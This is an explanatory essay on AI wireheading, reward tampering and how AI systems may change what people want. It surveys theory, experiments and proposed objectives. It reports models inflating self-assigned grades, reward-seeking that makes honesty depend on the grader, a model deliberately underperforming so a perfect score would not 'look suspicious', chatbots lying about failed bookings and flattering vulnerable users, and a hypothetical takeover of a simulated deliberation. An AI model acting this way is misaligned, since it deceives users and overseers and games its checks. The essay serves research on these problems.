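The other kind of tampering changes the reward function's input. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau represent it with a delusion box, a device that a machine can program to change what its senses receive from the world. They ask which of four ideal machines would use the box.

A machine that maximises reward will use a box that sets its incoming reward to 1, the maximum, for ever, if it thinks it is likely enough to have one. Let P be the probability it gives to having such a box, and r the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), even if the machine assumes perfect rewards in a world without a box. The machine therefore uses the box, at the latest, once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is two-thirds when r is 0.5.

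A machine with a goal defined by its observations fakes the observations that count as success. A machine with the goal of predicting its observations feeds itself predictable ones. Only the machine with the goal of gaining knowledge avoids constantly faking its observations, because fake observations would teach it nothing about the outside world.

A deluded machine may still be harmful. Ring and Orseau also consider worlds that can alter the machine's code. Once its reward is fixed at the maximum, the reward-maximising machine only has to secure its own survival. They show that, in a simple case, it behaves exactly like a machine built to survive.

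Everitt and colleagues build a delusion box into their grid. The machine sees only four nearby squares, and it can add fake diamonds to what it sees. It fills its view with diamonds and walks to the goal area.

When the machine and its reward function share a camera, the machine has a reason not to block the view, because it needs to see where it is going. That reason disappears if they have separate cameras. A person who rates the machine's work, such as Anna, is like a reward function with a separate camera, because the machine can give her false reports about the environment while keeping accurate ones for itself.

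Hibbard's solution is to compute the reward from the machine's own model of the world. If the machine has taped pictures to its lens, its model includes that fact and still shows an empty goal area. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, compare this with Robert Nozick's experience machine, which offers a lifetime of pleasant illusions. A machine that maximises reward would plug itself in, but one whose goal concerns the state of the world would not.

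Hibbard's solution requires an accurate model. He replies in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that a machine with a bad model has simpler problems than wireheading. Someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair. The reward function must also interpret the model correctly. If retraining made the machine's internal pattern for "diamond" mean "rock", the same reward function would reward the opposite behaviour.

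Everitt and Hutter suggest allowing the machine to take an action only if the rewards it expects to observe match the rewards it would expect given its beliefs about what is valuable. This test doesn't require anyone to interpret the model. Suppose a chess machine assigns a 30% probability to a position counting as a win, but a 99% probability to its sensor reporting one. The mismatch suggests that the sensor will be wrong, so the rule forbids the action that leads to that position.

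These methods can stop a machine from deceiving itself, but like a perfect smile detector, they do not reduce the outcome version's incentive to alter people.

### When the reward function is a person

Wei Dai's three functions closely match these designs. The outcome version corresponds to the standard machine, and the rolling version to the two designs that judge by the current reward function. A machine that foresees changes would turn the rolling version into the fixed one for the same reason the machine in the grid avoids the user.

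But the results for code depend on the three assumptions, and human preferences don't satisfy them. In the grid, a flipped parameter has no effect until the machine acts on it, whereas people act on their preferences themselves. Suppose Ruth wants a perfect lawn, but will play football on it if she ever takes up the game. A machine that scores everything by her present wishes gets a higher score by keeping her away from football, even if it ignores every later change to its own objective. Its action affects Ruth's wishes, which affect the lawn and therefore the score. The robot that blocked its partner's way to the onion pot in *Overcooked* had the same incentive.

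People's wants also carry information. If Ruth suddenly wants a plumber, she probably has a leak. A machine that plans for what it might learn could therefore have a reason to stir up her wishes or worries just to see what they reveal.

A designer can reasonably insist that a reward function shouldn't score its own future versions, but can't ask people to stop caring about who they will become, including what they will want. For example, if a smoker wishes he didn't want cigarettes, his current preferences give a machine a reason to change what he wants. He would welcome that influence, and a machine with no incentive to influence him wouldn't give him the help he wants.

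The grid is also convenient because there is a right answer about what the user wants, which is diamonds. Everitt and colleagues assume a fixed task throughout, but *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* drops that assumption. A direct learner serving Bob would try to learn his intended reward function, but Bob has one before he sees the conspiracy content and a different one afterwards.

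### The easy and hard problems of wireheading

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, divides wireheading into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is that a standard machine learns to predict the output of its reward program and tries to make that output as high as possible, so it gains by replacing the program. Judging by the present reward function solves this problem. The machine runs each predicted future through the reward program it has now and picks the future with the highest score. Replacing the program doesn't raise that score, so the machine has no reason to do it.

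The solution works because designers can give the machine the whole evaluation function. They can't do that with a person's values, because nobody knows how to write them down. They can only tell the machine where to find them, with an instruction such as "whatever Ruth wants". Programmers call this a pointer, which gives the location of content instead of the content itself. If the machine changes what Ruth wants, the instruction then refers to her new wants. The hard problem is to make a machine serve the values a pointer refers to without giving it a reason to change them.

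The grid can illustrate this if the machine can also rewire the user to want rocks as well as diamonds. If the direct learner is trying to find out what the user wanted at the start, rewiring gains nothing and the best score is still 1. If it is trying to find out what the user will want in the end, it can rewire the user, gather everything and score 3. The user will sincerely confirm that this is right, so the evidence is accurate, and the reward function is untouched. Making the user's original wishes the learning target prevents this but brings back the lock-in of the fixed version.

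*Value learners & wireheading* proposes a quick check for any design, which is to ask whether the machine would gain by pressing a magic button that rewrites human brains. Its example is a machine that flags pictures of the digit 9 and learns from people's corrections, a task unrelated to anyone's happiness. If the machine judges its actions by the standard those corrections will later produce, it would gain by making people approve of every flag. The suggested fix is to have it plan with a model in which its actions can't affect the corrections, though the essay calls this "a sort of weird doublethink".

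Even a complete definition can work like a pointer if the machine can't compute what it implies. Demski imagines a machine that must do whatever an ideal version of human society would decide after long deliberation, as in Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition. The machine can't simulate such a society, so it has to reason about what the society would conclude. Suppose it works out that the society would build a simulation of our world, with an exact copy of the machine inside, and that the copy could break out and take over the deliberation. The copy does whatever the machine does, so by deciding to take over, the machine can make the society's conclusion something easy to satisfy. Demski tentatively suggests that the machine should act as if its choices affected only the real world, even when it has worked out that they also affect the society's conclusion.

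## Do trained AI systems behave this way?

The machines in the grid and the delusion box pursue their score because somebody defined them that way. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody writes a goal into them. Long before they had much evidence, AI researchers were arguing about whether training produces anything like the standard machine.

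### Does reward become a goal?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that people were wrong to expect this. In the training methods he had in mind, a system's actions are given a numerical reward, and an algorithm strengthens whatever processes inside the system led to high reward. The system doesn't need to know that the reward exists. Suppose training rewards a robot for eating pizza. Turner calls the robot a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward without the pizza to eating the pizza without the reward. He expected most trained systems to pursue something more like the pizza.

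If Turner is right, much of the theory of reward tampering describes machines that ordinary training won't produce. But in a note added in 2023, he limited his claim to methods that don't plan with a model of the world. The claim therefore doesn't cover the standard machine in the grid, which predicts the reward from each plan and picks the plan with the highest. The writer gwern objected that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* discusses this argument.

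Abram Demski agrees with Turner that it isn't true by definition that trained systems seek reward, but he worries that training can't rule it out. Bensinger's machine that wanted digits of pi escaped correction by making diamonds, and a system that wants reward can escape it the same way as long as its trainers reward diamonds. The trainers could penalise the system for touching the reward circuitry, but Demski points out that it could still manipulate people.

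Turner answered that the order of events might matter. If a system comes to value diamonds before it learns anything about its own training, and already earns nearly full reward, later training has little left to change. Demski doubted that order matters that much in large neural networks.

Turner has since conceded that language models, which are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, may already represent reward in ways that reinforcement learning can strengthen. He still predicts that ordinary training won't spontaneously produce a system that usually picks reward over the task and interferes with the reward signal to get it. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic gradually nudged a model towards rewriting its own reward function, and the model did so in far fewer than 1% of trials.

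It is hard to tell which of the two positions is right by watching a system that behaves well, because a system that values diamonds and one that values reward would collect the same diamonds. It is also hard to tell when a system cheats, because it may be cheating out of habit rather than because it values reward.

### Models that grade their own work

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, by David Africa and Hans Ting, begins with a short proof about when manipulating a score is the best policy. In the proof, a machine receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. One action, w, is available in every situation and always brings a reward of 1. Honest work brings at most r on average, where r < 1. The machine multiplies the value of a reward by γ for each step of delay, where 0 ≤ γ < 1.

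Choosing w for ever earns 1 + γ + γ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − γ). No plan can earn more. Working honestly for one step, then doing whatever is best, earns at most r + γ/(1 − γ). So w is ahead by at least

1/(1 − γ) − r − γ/(1 − γ) = 1 − r

which is more than zero. If honest work earns 0.8, every honest step loses the machine at least 0.2.

The result holds even when γ is 0 and the machine maximizes only the next step's score. Influencing Bob raised the total score only over three steps or more, because his first reaction lowered the score. A machine that can write its own score has no such loss to recover, so a short horizon doesn't prevent it from doing so. The proof assumes that w never stops working. It no longer holds if an auditor might notice and take the action away, or if honest work could already score 1.

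Africa and Ting then trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds. In the control runs, the reward was an outside measure of accuracy. In the "honest" runs, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the "selfgrade" runs, the grade was the reward.

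On summaries, the self-grading Llama model's reward climbed to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control runs, both were about 0.20. Inflation, the average grade minus the average accuracy, was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and 0.55 when it didn't. So more than half of the inflation was overconfidence that was present even when the grade didn't affect the reward, and the link to reward accounts for the other 0.37. On film reviews, where right and wrong are clearer, inflation under self-grading was only about 0.20.

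That pattern fits the proof, in which the advantage of cheating is 1 − r. Summaries scored low on the outside measure, so cheating had the largest advantage there. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades, which suggests that a model can learn to cheat and to do the task at the same time.

This is a very simple kind of score tampering, since the experimenters let the models write the score. It doesn't settle the dispute about goals, because Africa and Ting used one of the methods that Turner's claim covers, and a model that always writes "1" may only have a well-rewarded habit of doing so.

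Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, to answer a question and then grade its own answer from 0 to 9. The grade served as the reward for the answer, but the model got no direct reward for choosing a high grade. Across 60 training runs, the models ended up in very different states, including bliss and word salad. One learned to describe its answer as "a complete and well-structured draft" worth full marks, which raised the score by influencing its own judgment as the grader. Zhong calls the project a toy, and most runs did not end this way.

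*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a 2026 conference paper, describes four games built with loopholes, including one that allowed reward tampering and one that relied on self-evaluation. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

### Does the model care what its grader thinks?

People often confuse reward hacking with reward-seeking. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026), who works at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, describes reward hacking as getting high reward in a way the designers didn't intend, and reward-seeking as reasoning about what will get reward and acting on the answer. An AI that steers a boat in circles to collect points in a racing game is reward hacking, but it isn't reward-seeking because it has no concept of reward. A model that could cheat on a programming test, but refrains because a grader would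 probably catch it, is reward-seeking even though it does nothing wrong on the test.

That second model is the diamond-making reward-lover from Demski's argument. Finding one requires changing what a model believes about the grader and seeing whether its behaviour changes too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run, before any safety training.

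They couldn't simply tell the model what its grader liked, since a capable model may take such a statement for a test. Instead they trained it further on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks that described the grader's tastes as fact. Teaching it one fact wasn't enough either. A model that learns that graders like a certain style of code may adopt the style because it assumes users like it too. So the documents set the grader against somebody else. One copy of the model learned that the grader preferred a style and users its opposite, and a second copy learned the reverse. If G is the grader, D the other party and f the style, the measure is

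rate of f when G likes f and D doesn't − rate of f when D likes f and G doesn't

A positive gap means the model favors the grader. This gap, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew during training. The gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, changed comparatively little.

In one test of honesty, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it.

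| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing | Breaks it if it believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise about 87% of the time before it read any of the documents, so its honesty in the last column came almost entirely from a belief about who was grading. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the researchers' shorter account, describes a second test with the same pattern, in which the model has to falsify regulatory reports to avoid bad consequences.

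This is the best evidence so far that training can move a system towards Demski's reward-lover. It still doesn't meet Turner's standard, because the model didn't tamper with the grader and only tried to produce what it would reward. The evidence also comes from versions of the model that the public never used, mostly on programming tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the result on Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published copies from before and after this kind of training, and found no such effect. It is unclear whether the difference comes from the amount of training, the tasks or the size of the model.

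The companies' own reports, as described by Højmark and colleagues, give further evidence that models take their graders into account. A Claude Mythos model got unauthorised access to the correct answers in a test and submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Anthropic's researchers found an internal pattern in Claude Fable 5 that represented the grader. Suppressing this pattern during training changed the model's behaviour and reduced the reward it earned.

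*Physics of RL* offers a toy model in which the variety of training tasks determines whether training favours an interest in graders. In an invented example, every ten rounds of training on a task double the strength of any habit that earns reward on it. A trick that works on only one task starts out a thousand times as strong as reward-seeking, which works on all of them. After 200 rounds on that one task, both have doubled twenty times, so the trick is still a thousand times as strong. If the 200 rounds are instead split evenly over ten tasks, each task's own trick doubles only twice, while reward-seeking still doubles twenty times and ends up about 260 times as strong as any trick. Developers vary training tasks partly to stop models relying on narrow tricks, so if the toy model is right, this practice may encourage reward-seeking.

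In December 2026, researchers from four organisations published Trait Selection Decomposition, a general framework for measuring such pressures. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents the framework and examines why some traits become more common during training. The aim is to use measurements to test arguments about training, which have mostly been qualitative.

### When the grader is a user

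None of these graders was a person with wants of their own. A model that learns to score well with its grader could behave quite differently if the grader were Alice, who can be soothed, misinformed or persuaded.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with simulated users. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model already trained to be safe, and had other language models play its users and give a thumbs up or thumbs down. They trained the model on those ratings after each round of conversations, then repeated the process. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme.

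The model learned different behaviors depending on what users would reward. When users in a therapy setting said they badly wanted to take drugs or commit theft, it learned to encourage them. When users expressed political opinions, it learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion. Both responses are flattery, because they endorse a wish or view the user already held. In a third setting, the model tried to book a ticket through a tool that failed. Users couldn't see the failure, so the model learned to tell them the booking had gone through, or to suggest the trip was a bad idea because of the weather. These lies corrupt the score by misinforming the person who gives it, as the false reports to Anna did.

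The fourth setting comes closest to changing what somebody wants. Simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gave better ratings later in the conversation if they had tried it and enjoyed it. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues call this setting unrealistic. The conversations also had at most two exchanges, so training could not reward gradual influence over a longer period, and nobody could check whether a user who tried smoking would still want to smoke a year later.

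Few real patients would reward a therapist for recommending drugs, so Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the therapy users easy to exploit and the rest sensible. The background text for the 2% contained hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognize these hints, encouraged those users, and gave everyone else proper advice. A company that checked 100 random conversations would find only two with such users on average, and about one sample in eight would contain none.

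The researchers' fixes worked poorly. Mixing safety examples into the training reduced the harm only a little, though the model did better on standard safety tests. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations helped more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The models were small by today's standards, and the researchers chose the simulated users' faults, so the experiment doesn't show how often this behavior occurs. It does show that a tiny minority of users is enough for a model to learn two ways of behaving.

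### Flattery outside the laboratory

Something like the first half of that experiment happened in public the following year. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it praised nearly everything they said. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. On 2 May, the company said the new version had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

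OpenAI said that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, and that this, together with other changes, had probably weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. There was little warning of the problem. Users in small trials seemed to like the new version and it did well on the company's tests, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

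Here the model flattered real people, and their ratings probably contributed. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model singled out vulnerable users, as the model in the simulation did, or that it interfered with the ratings. No one measured whether a few days of praise changed what people wanted.

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues addressed that question more directly in a larger study, published in January 2026. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that might distort a person's picture of reality, replace their own value judgements, or lead them to act against their values. In one example, a user had the model write a delicate personal message and apparently sent it word for word. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common in those about relationships and other personal matters.

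Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential of this kind, so an objective that rewarded approval in the moment would favour them. The ratings don't show that Anthropic trained Claude towards such conversations, and a transcript rarely shows what a person came to want afterwards. Someone who asks Claude to write a difficult letter may get a useful letter and still have exactly the same values the next morning.

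### Lasting changes in what people want

There is the least evidence for the outcome that matters most to this subject, which is that a system trained on satisfaction changes what people want. AI can change people's minds, though. Besides the dialogues that weakened belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months, Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which writing with an opinionated AI assistant shifted people's views on policy. In another, GPT-4 was given a few facts about its opponents, such as their age, and was more persuasive than a human debater 64.4% of the time.

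But these experimenters set out to change people's opinions, or gave the assistant an opinion to push. Their results show that AI systems can change opinions, but not that a system rewarded for satisfying people would learn to do so by itself. A view about policy is also easier to shift than an ambition or an attachment.

Recommender systems have had longer to influence people, and their makers do train them on engagement. But it is hard to tell whether a recommender has changed what people like or only what they see. If a feed shows Bob more football, he will click on more football, even if he likes it no better than before. A fair test has to change the feed and then measure something other than clicks. Andrew Guess and colleagues did this during the 2020 US election, when they moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. Over three months, those users spent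 much less time on the platforms and saw different material, but their political attitudes did not change measurably.

That is some evidence against a strong and rapid effect. It is weaker evidence against slow effects, since these people had already used the ordinary feeds for years, and three months without them might not undo their effects. Political attitudes may also be unusually hard to change. What people find boring, or how long they can bear to read, could change more easily, but the study wasn't about that.

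Tomašev and colleagues approach the long run with a simulation. Each person has values V, and an AI assistant has a picture M of those values, which it updates from what the person is like now. Circumstances favour some values E, which move over time. Leaving out the influence of friends and random changes of mind, one step is

M′ = (1 − λ)M + λV

V′ = V + α(M − V) + w(E − V)

Here λ is how fast the assistant updates its picture, α is how strongly that picture pulls on the person, and w is how fast the person learns from experience. If circumstances drift by v at each step, a person without an assistant settles at a distance v/w behind them. With an assistant, a little algebra gives a distance of

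(v/w) × (1 + α/λ)

With α at 0.2 and λ at 0.05, the person lags five times as far behind. The assistant serves a slightly outdated version of the person, which keeps the person closer to that version. This lock-in can occur without any reward for keeping people the same.

The simulation's results all depend on α, which is an assumed input. If assistants barely influence people's values, α is near zero and the extra lag disappears. Measuring α would require randomly giving assistants to some people and withholding them from others, then asking both groups over several years what they care about. This would be difficult because the assistants would change during the study and most of the second group's friends would be using one.

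## Can a better objective avoid these outcomes?

It is hard to measure how much a machine changes people, so it would be better to choose an objective that gives it no reason to change them. The best-known proposal comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he argues that AI researchers have relied on a "standard model", in which people give a machine a fixed, known objective and the machine finds a way to achieve it. People can rarely state everything they care about, so the machine pursues an incomplete goal.

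Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* sets out three principles for a different kind of machine. First, its only objective is to maximise the realisation of human preferences. Second, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are. Third, its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. The first principle is a preference-satisfaction objective, so any protection against degenerate optima has to come from the other two.

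### What uncertainty fixes

A machine that is unsure what someone wants has a reason to ask. Suppose it has a plan that is 80% likely to be worth 10 to the person and 20% likely to be worth −30. Going ahead without asking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average. If the machine describes the plan first and the person can refuse it, a bad plan scores 0 instead of −30, so asking is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average.

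If u is the unknown value of a machine's plan, asking a person whether to go ahead is worth E[max(u, 0)]. This is never less than E[u], the value of going ahead without asking, or 0, the value of doing nothing. The same calculation gives the machine a reason to let people switch it off. Both results assume that asking loses no value and that the person judges the plan correctly. A machine that was already certain of u would gain nothing by asking.

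In *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans* (2020), Russell gave the physicist Sean Carroll a starker example. A machine that has to reduce carbon dioxide works out that killing everyone would achieve this. If it is uncertain whether people want to live, it asks permission without needing to be programmed to ask, and they refuse. Russell said that in small simulated worlds, robots with this kind of objective did ask permission, and the simulated humans taught them, for instance by showing them a pit to avoid.

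Uncertainty also makes a machine cautious about side effects. If it doesn't know whether people value some feature of the world, it will generally leave that feature alone.

### What uncertainty leaves open

Suppose the same machine can also make the person want the plan. If it scores the plan by what the person wants afterwards, it is sure to get 10 this way, which is 2 more than the expected score from asking. It will therefore change the person's mind instead of asking if doing so lowers the score by less than 2. Its uncertainty about what the person wants doesn't prevent this, because changing the person's mind removes that uncertainty just as asking would.

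Making the person's original wishes the thing to be learned would remove this incentive, but it would bring back lock-in.

Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* considers the worry that a machine might make people easier to satisfy. According to a reader's summary, *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, his answer is that the machine should optimise the reward itself, meaning people's preferences, instead of a proxy for it. The reader couldn't see how this would work, since even people act on proxies. Russell's answer helps with a machine that fakes a signal of approval, but not with Bob, whose preferences really have changed by the time he wants conspiracy content.

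Russell makes another, more useful suggestion in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*. People could compare whole future lives, as if watching a film of each from start to finish, and machines could learn to predict which life each person would prefer. A film of Bob's life would show the machine turning him into a conspiracy theorist, and he could reject that life because of it. But Bob has to watch the films at some particular time, and he might choose differently after the machine has changed him.

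Russell also asks whether someone who prefers A to B would ever choose to start preferring B, a question repeated in another reader's essay, *Are Humans 'Human Compatible'?*. A smoker who wishes he didn't want cigarettes would. For someone without such a wish, the question favours the preferences they already have, though people don't always know what those are. Russell gives the example of durian, a pungent fruit that some people love and others can't bear. He has never tried it, so he doesn't know whether he would like it. A helpful machine should give more weight to his opinion after tasting it than to his guess beforehand. But a machine that always trusts the later opinion will also trust the opinion of altered Bob.

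Russell told Carroll that the gap between an idealised person with stable preferences and real people was probably the hardest conceptual part of his programme. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists changeable preferences among the open problems. His proposal still makes a machine easier to correct when it is mistaken about what people want now, and many ordinary mistakes are of this kind.

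### Six other ways to choose a judge

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Micah Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for a person whose preferences can change. Two, the real-time and initial-reward objectives, fail for Bob and Derek. The table shows what the other six recommend in three cases: Bob with his original outlook; Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate it; and a reader who still trusts the recommendations.

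| Objective | Bob | Derek | Trusting reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's final preferences judge everything | Conspiracy content | Poetry until the last step | News |
| Preferences as they would have developed without the machine | Nothing | Poetry for ever | Clickbait for ever |
| No influence allowed | Nothing | Nothing | News |
| Plan one step ahead | Nothing | Urges him into poetry | Clickbait, then news |
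| One privileged set of preferences | Depends on the set | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| Every reachable version of the person must agree | Nothing | Nothing | News |

**Final reward** scores every step by the preferences the person has at the end:

Σ R_θH(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed from t = 0 to t = H − 1

This objective seems attractive because people often understand an experience better afterwards. It handles the clickbait case correctly, but it gives no weight to original Bob's preferences. Even with a horizon of one step, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist scores 100, because altered Bob is the judge, while leaving him alone scores 10. Under the real-time objective, influencing Bob took three steps to score higher than leaving him alone.

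In Derek's odder case, the machine keeps him writing poetry he hates, then leaves him alone at the last step. His old ambition then returns, and by that standard the whole period counts as a success.

Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this objective, because people rate an answer after reading it. A model can therefore get higher ratings by flattering or persuading the rater. The objective could count only hindsight judgments that the machine hasn't shaped, but that requires a way to tell which changes in people's preferences the machine caused.

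**Natural-shifts reward** uses the preferences people would have developed if the machine had done nothing:

Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | π_noop) × R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

This objective scores each step by the preferences the person would have had without the machine. The machine therefore can't gain by changing those preferences, but they can still develop naturally. Suppose Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist. Without the machine he would recover after one step, so the objective scores every later step by his recovered outlook. Over three steps, the best plan is to show him the conspiracy content once, which earns 100 points, and then leave him alone, which earns 10 points a step. The initial-reward objective would have kept him a conspiracy theorist for ever.

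This objective fails the reader because it favors clickbait. If the machine did nothing unusual, the reader would see ordinary news and stay trusting, and a trusting reader scores clickbait at 8 and news at 5. Over ten steps, the objective therefore gives clickbait 80 points and news 50, even though the real reader lost trust after the first clickbait headline. The objective also fails Derek, because he would have stayed ambitious without the machine.

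Natural development isn't always good, either. If someone would never learn to enjoy reading without a tutor, the pleasure a tutor could bring them doesn't count under an objective based on natural development. Supporters of such an objective can reply that it is safer than letting the machine decide what counts as growth.

### Forbidding influence

The next objective makes non-influence a condition. It maximises the real-time total, Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), but only over policies π for which

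P(ξ^θ | π) = P(ξ^θ | π_noop)

Carroll and colleagues propose requiring that the person's mind develop exactly as it would have without the machine, because the real-time objective seems reasonable when the machine cannot influence the person. With this requirement, the objective gives acceptable results for Bob, Derek and the reader.

This objective also forbids useful influence. An AI personal trainer couldn't motivate Diana even if she had hired it to, and a therapy chatbot couldn't help anyone recover. Since θ includes beliefs, a correct warning about ice on the road might count as influence if it changed how someone felt about driving. The machine would also have to let Bob find conspiracy theories by himself, because stopping him would change his natural development. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues consider, the system could only do nothing. That may be acceptable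 for a system whose job doesn't involve changing anyone.

**One-step planning**, or myopic reward, tries to remove the incentive by hiding the future from the machine. At each step t, it chooses the action that maximises

R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

The machine never accepts a loss now to have an easier person to please later, so original Bob is safe. It still shows clickbait, because that increases its reward immediately.

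A myopic machine also serves Charlie badly, since he always drinks one unit of water less than he aims for. Once he aims for three, he wants to drink three, so the machine makes him aim for four. That is the highest target in the example, and each increase makes him more anxious. Planning ahead would have revealed the problem. Myopia reliably rules out manipulation that needs several steps to work, but it also rules out patient teaching.

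### One privileged set of preferences

A designer who is convinced that one state of mind, θ*, is the right judge can use it throughout:

Σ R_θ*(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed from t = 0 to t = H − 1

The machine leaves Bob alone if the original Bob is the judge, but if the ambitious Derek is the judge, it urges Derek to pursue poetry forever, however much he comes to hate it. The formula doesn't determine which judge to use. The cases of Bob and Diana showed that two situations with identical numbers can call for opposite choices.

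Coherent Extrapolated Volition, or CEV, is Yudkowsky's attempt to specify whose judgment should take priority. The machine would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and had grown up further together. Unlike an objective based on current preferences, CEV allows for moral growth, so a machine built in 1650 would not keep punishing heretics just because people wanted that at the time. It also gives the machine a reason not to create a world of edited minds if these better-informed people would be horrified by it, even though everyone in that world would be content.

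The problem with coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is that nobody has ever been in the state of mind it requires. Carroll and colleagues compare it with ideal observer theory in ethics, which bases moral judgements on what a fully informed and impartial person would think. Roderick Firth, one of the theory's defenders, required this observer to be omniscient. Designers can't ask such a person to rate a machine's behaviour, so the machine has to work out what that person would say.

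That makes possible the takeover Demski described, in which the machine steers the imagined society's deliberation through a copy of itself. The imagined people may have a good reason to build the copy, since simulating our world would help them understand what they are deciding about. If the machine then makes them want something easy to satisfy, it is choosing the preferences it will be judged by, as it could under the outcome version.

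Programmers could specify that the imagined society never builds such copies. Demski objects that a machine's good behaviour shouldn't depend on what people happen to do. Even if the machine ignored its own influence over the deliberation, someone would still have to decide what counts as "knowing more" or "growing up further together". If the machine has any freedom to interpret those phrases, it can look for the easiest interpretation to satisfy. A supporter of CEV can answer that every objective needs some interpretation, and that CEV at least aims at the right thing.

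### Acting only when every version agrees

Carroll and colleagues' last objective, which they call ParetoUD, gives a veto to every state of mind the person could reach. For each θ, let

EU_θ(π) = E[Σ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)]

be the expected total if that state of mind judges every step under policy π. The machine may use π only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

Among the policies that pass, the machine must choose one that can't be improved for any θ without becoming worse for another. UD stands for "unambiguous desirability". The rule allows the machine to influence a person, provided that none of the people they might become would prefer that the machine had done nothing.

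Original Bob gives each step of inaction 10 points and each step in which the machine shows him the content -100. Three steps of inaction score 30, so any policy that shows the content even once scores lower and fails. Altered Bob thinks inaction is terrible, but it always passes because the rule uses inaction as the baseline. The machine therefore does nothing. It also does nothing for Diana, because her tired self vetoes every nudge.

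If every reachable state has a veto, adding states makes it more likely that a harmless act is blocked. Suppose each state has an independent 1% chance of objecting to the act. With 100 states, the act passes about 37% of the time. With 1,000, it passes about once in 23,000 times. Some of the states with a veto may be ones that only a brainwasher could produce.

Unanimous approval can also leave a person less satisfied. In Charlie's case, the rule permits the machine to make him anxious enough to aim for three units and drink two. Relaxed Charlie and both of his more anxious versions prefer two units to one, so they all approve, but Charlie ends up less satisfied than he was at the start. Carroll and colleagues mark this outcome as hard to assess.

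Kanwal and Tran object that the rule would often recommend inaction in practice, which makes alignment trivial. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is conservative, but say that if no action is unambiguously good, designers should reconsider whether to build the system at all. This reply is sensible for a new kind of persuasive chatbot but less convincing for a school or a hospital, where doing nothing also harms people.

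None of the six formulas directly covers creating beings, because each describes one person. Carroll and colleagues suggest that θ could instead represent the combined preferences of a group. Creating twenty million contented minds would then change θ. Under final reward, the new minds' preferences would count in judging the outcome. The ban on influence would forbid creating them, as well as any help that led people to have more children.

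### Choosing a good plan instead of the best one

Every degenerate optimum in the earlier examples came from a search for the highest score. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed the quantiliser, a machine that searches less hard for a high score. It starts with a probability distribution over actions that people consider fairly safe, such as the plans a careful human might suggest. It ranks these actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction, q.

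Suppose one plan in a million edits people's minds, and that plan has the highest score. A maximiser always chooses it. A quantiliser with q = 1% picks at random from the best 10,000 plans in the million, so it chooses the edit only once in 10,000 decisions on average. In general, picking from the top fraction q multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/q. The expected harm of any kind, including kinds nobody has thought to measure, is therefore at most 1/q times the expected harm of choosing at random from the original distribution.

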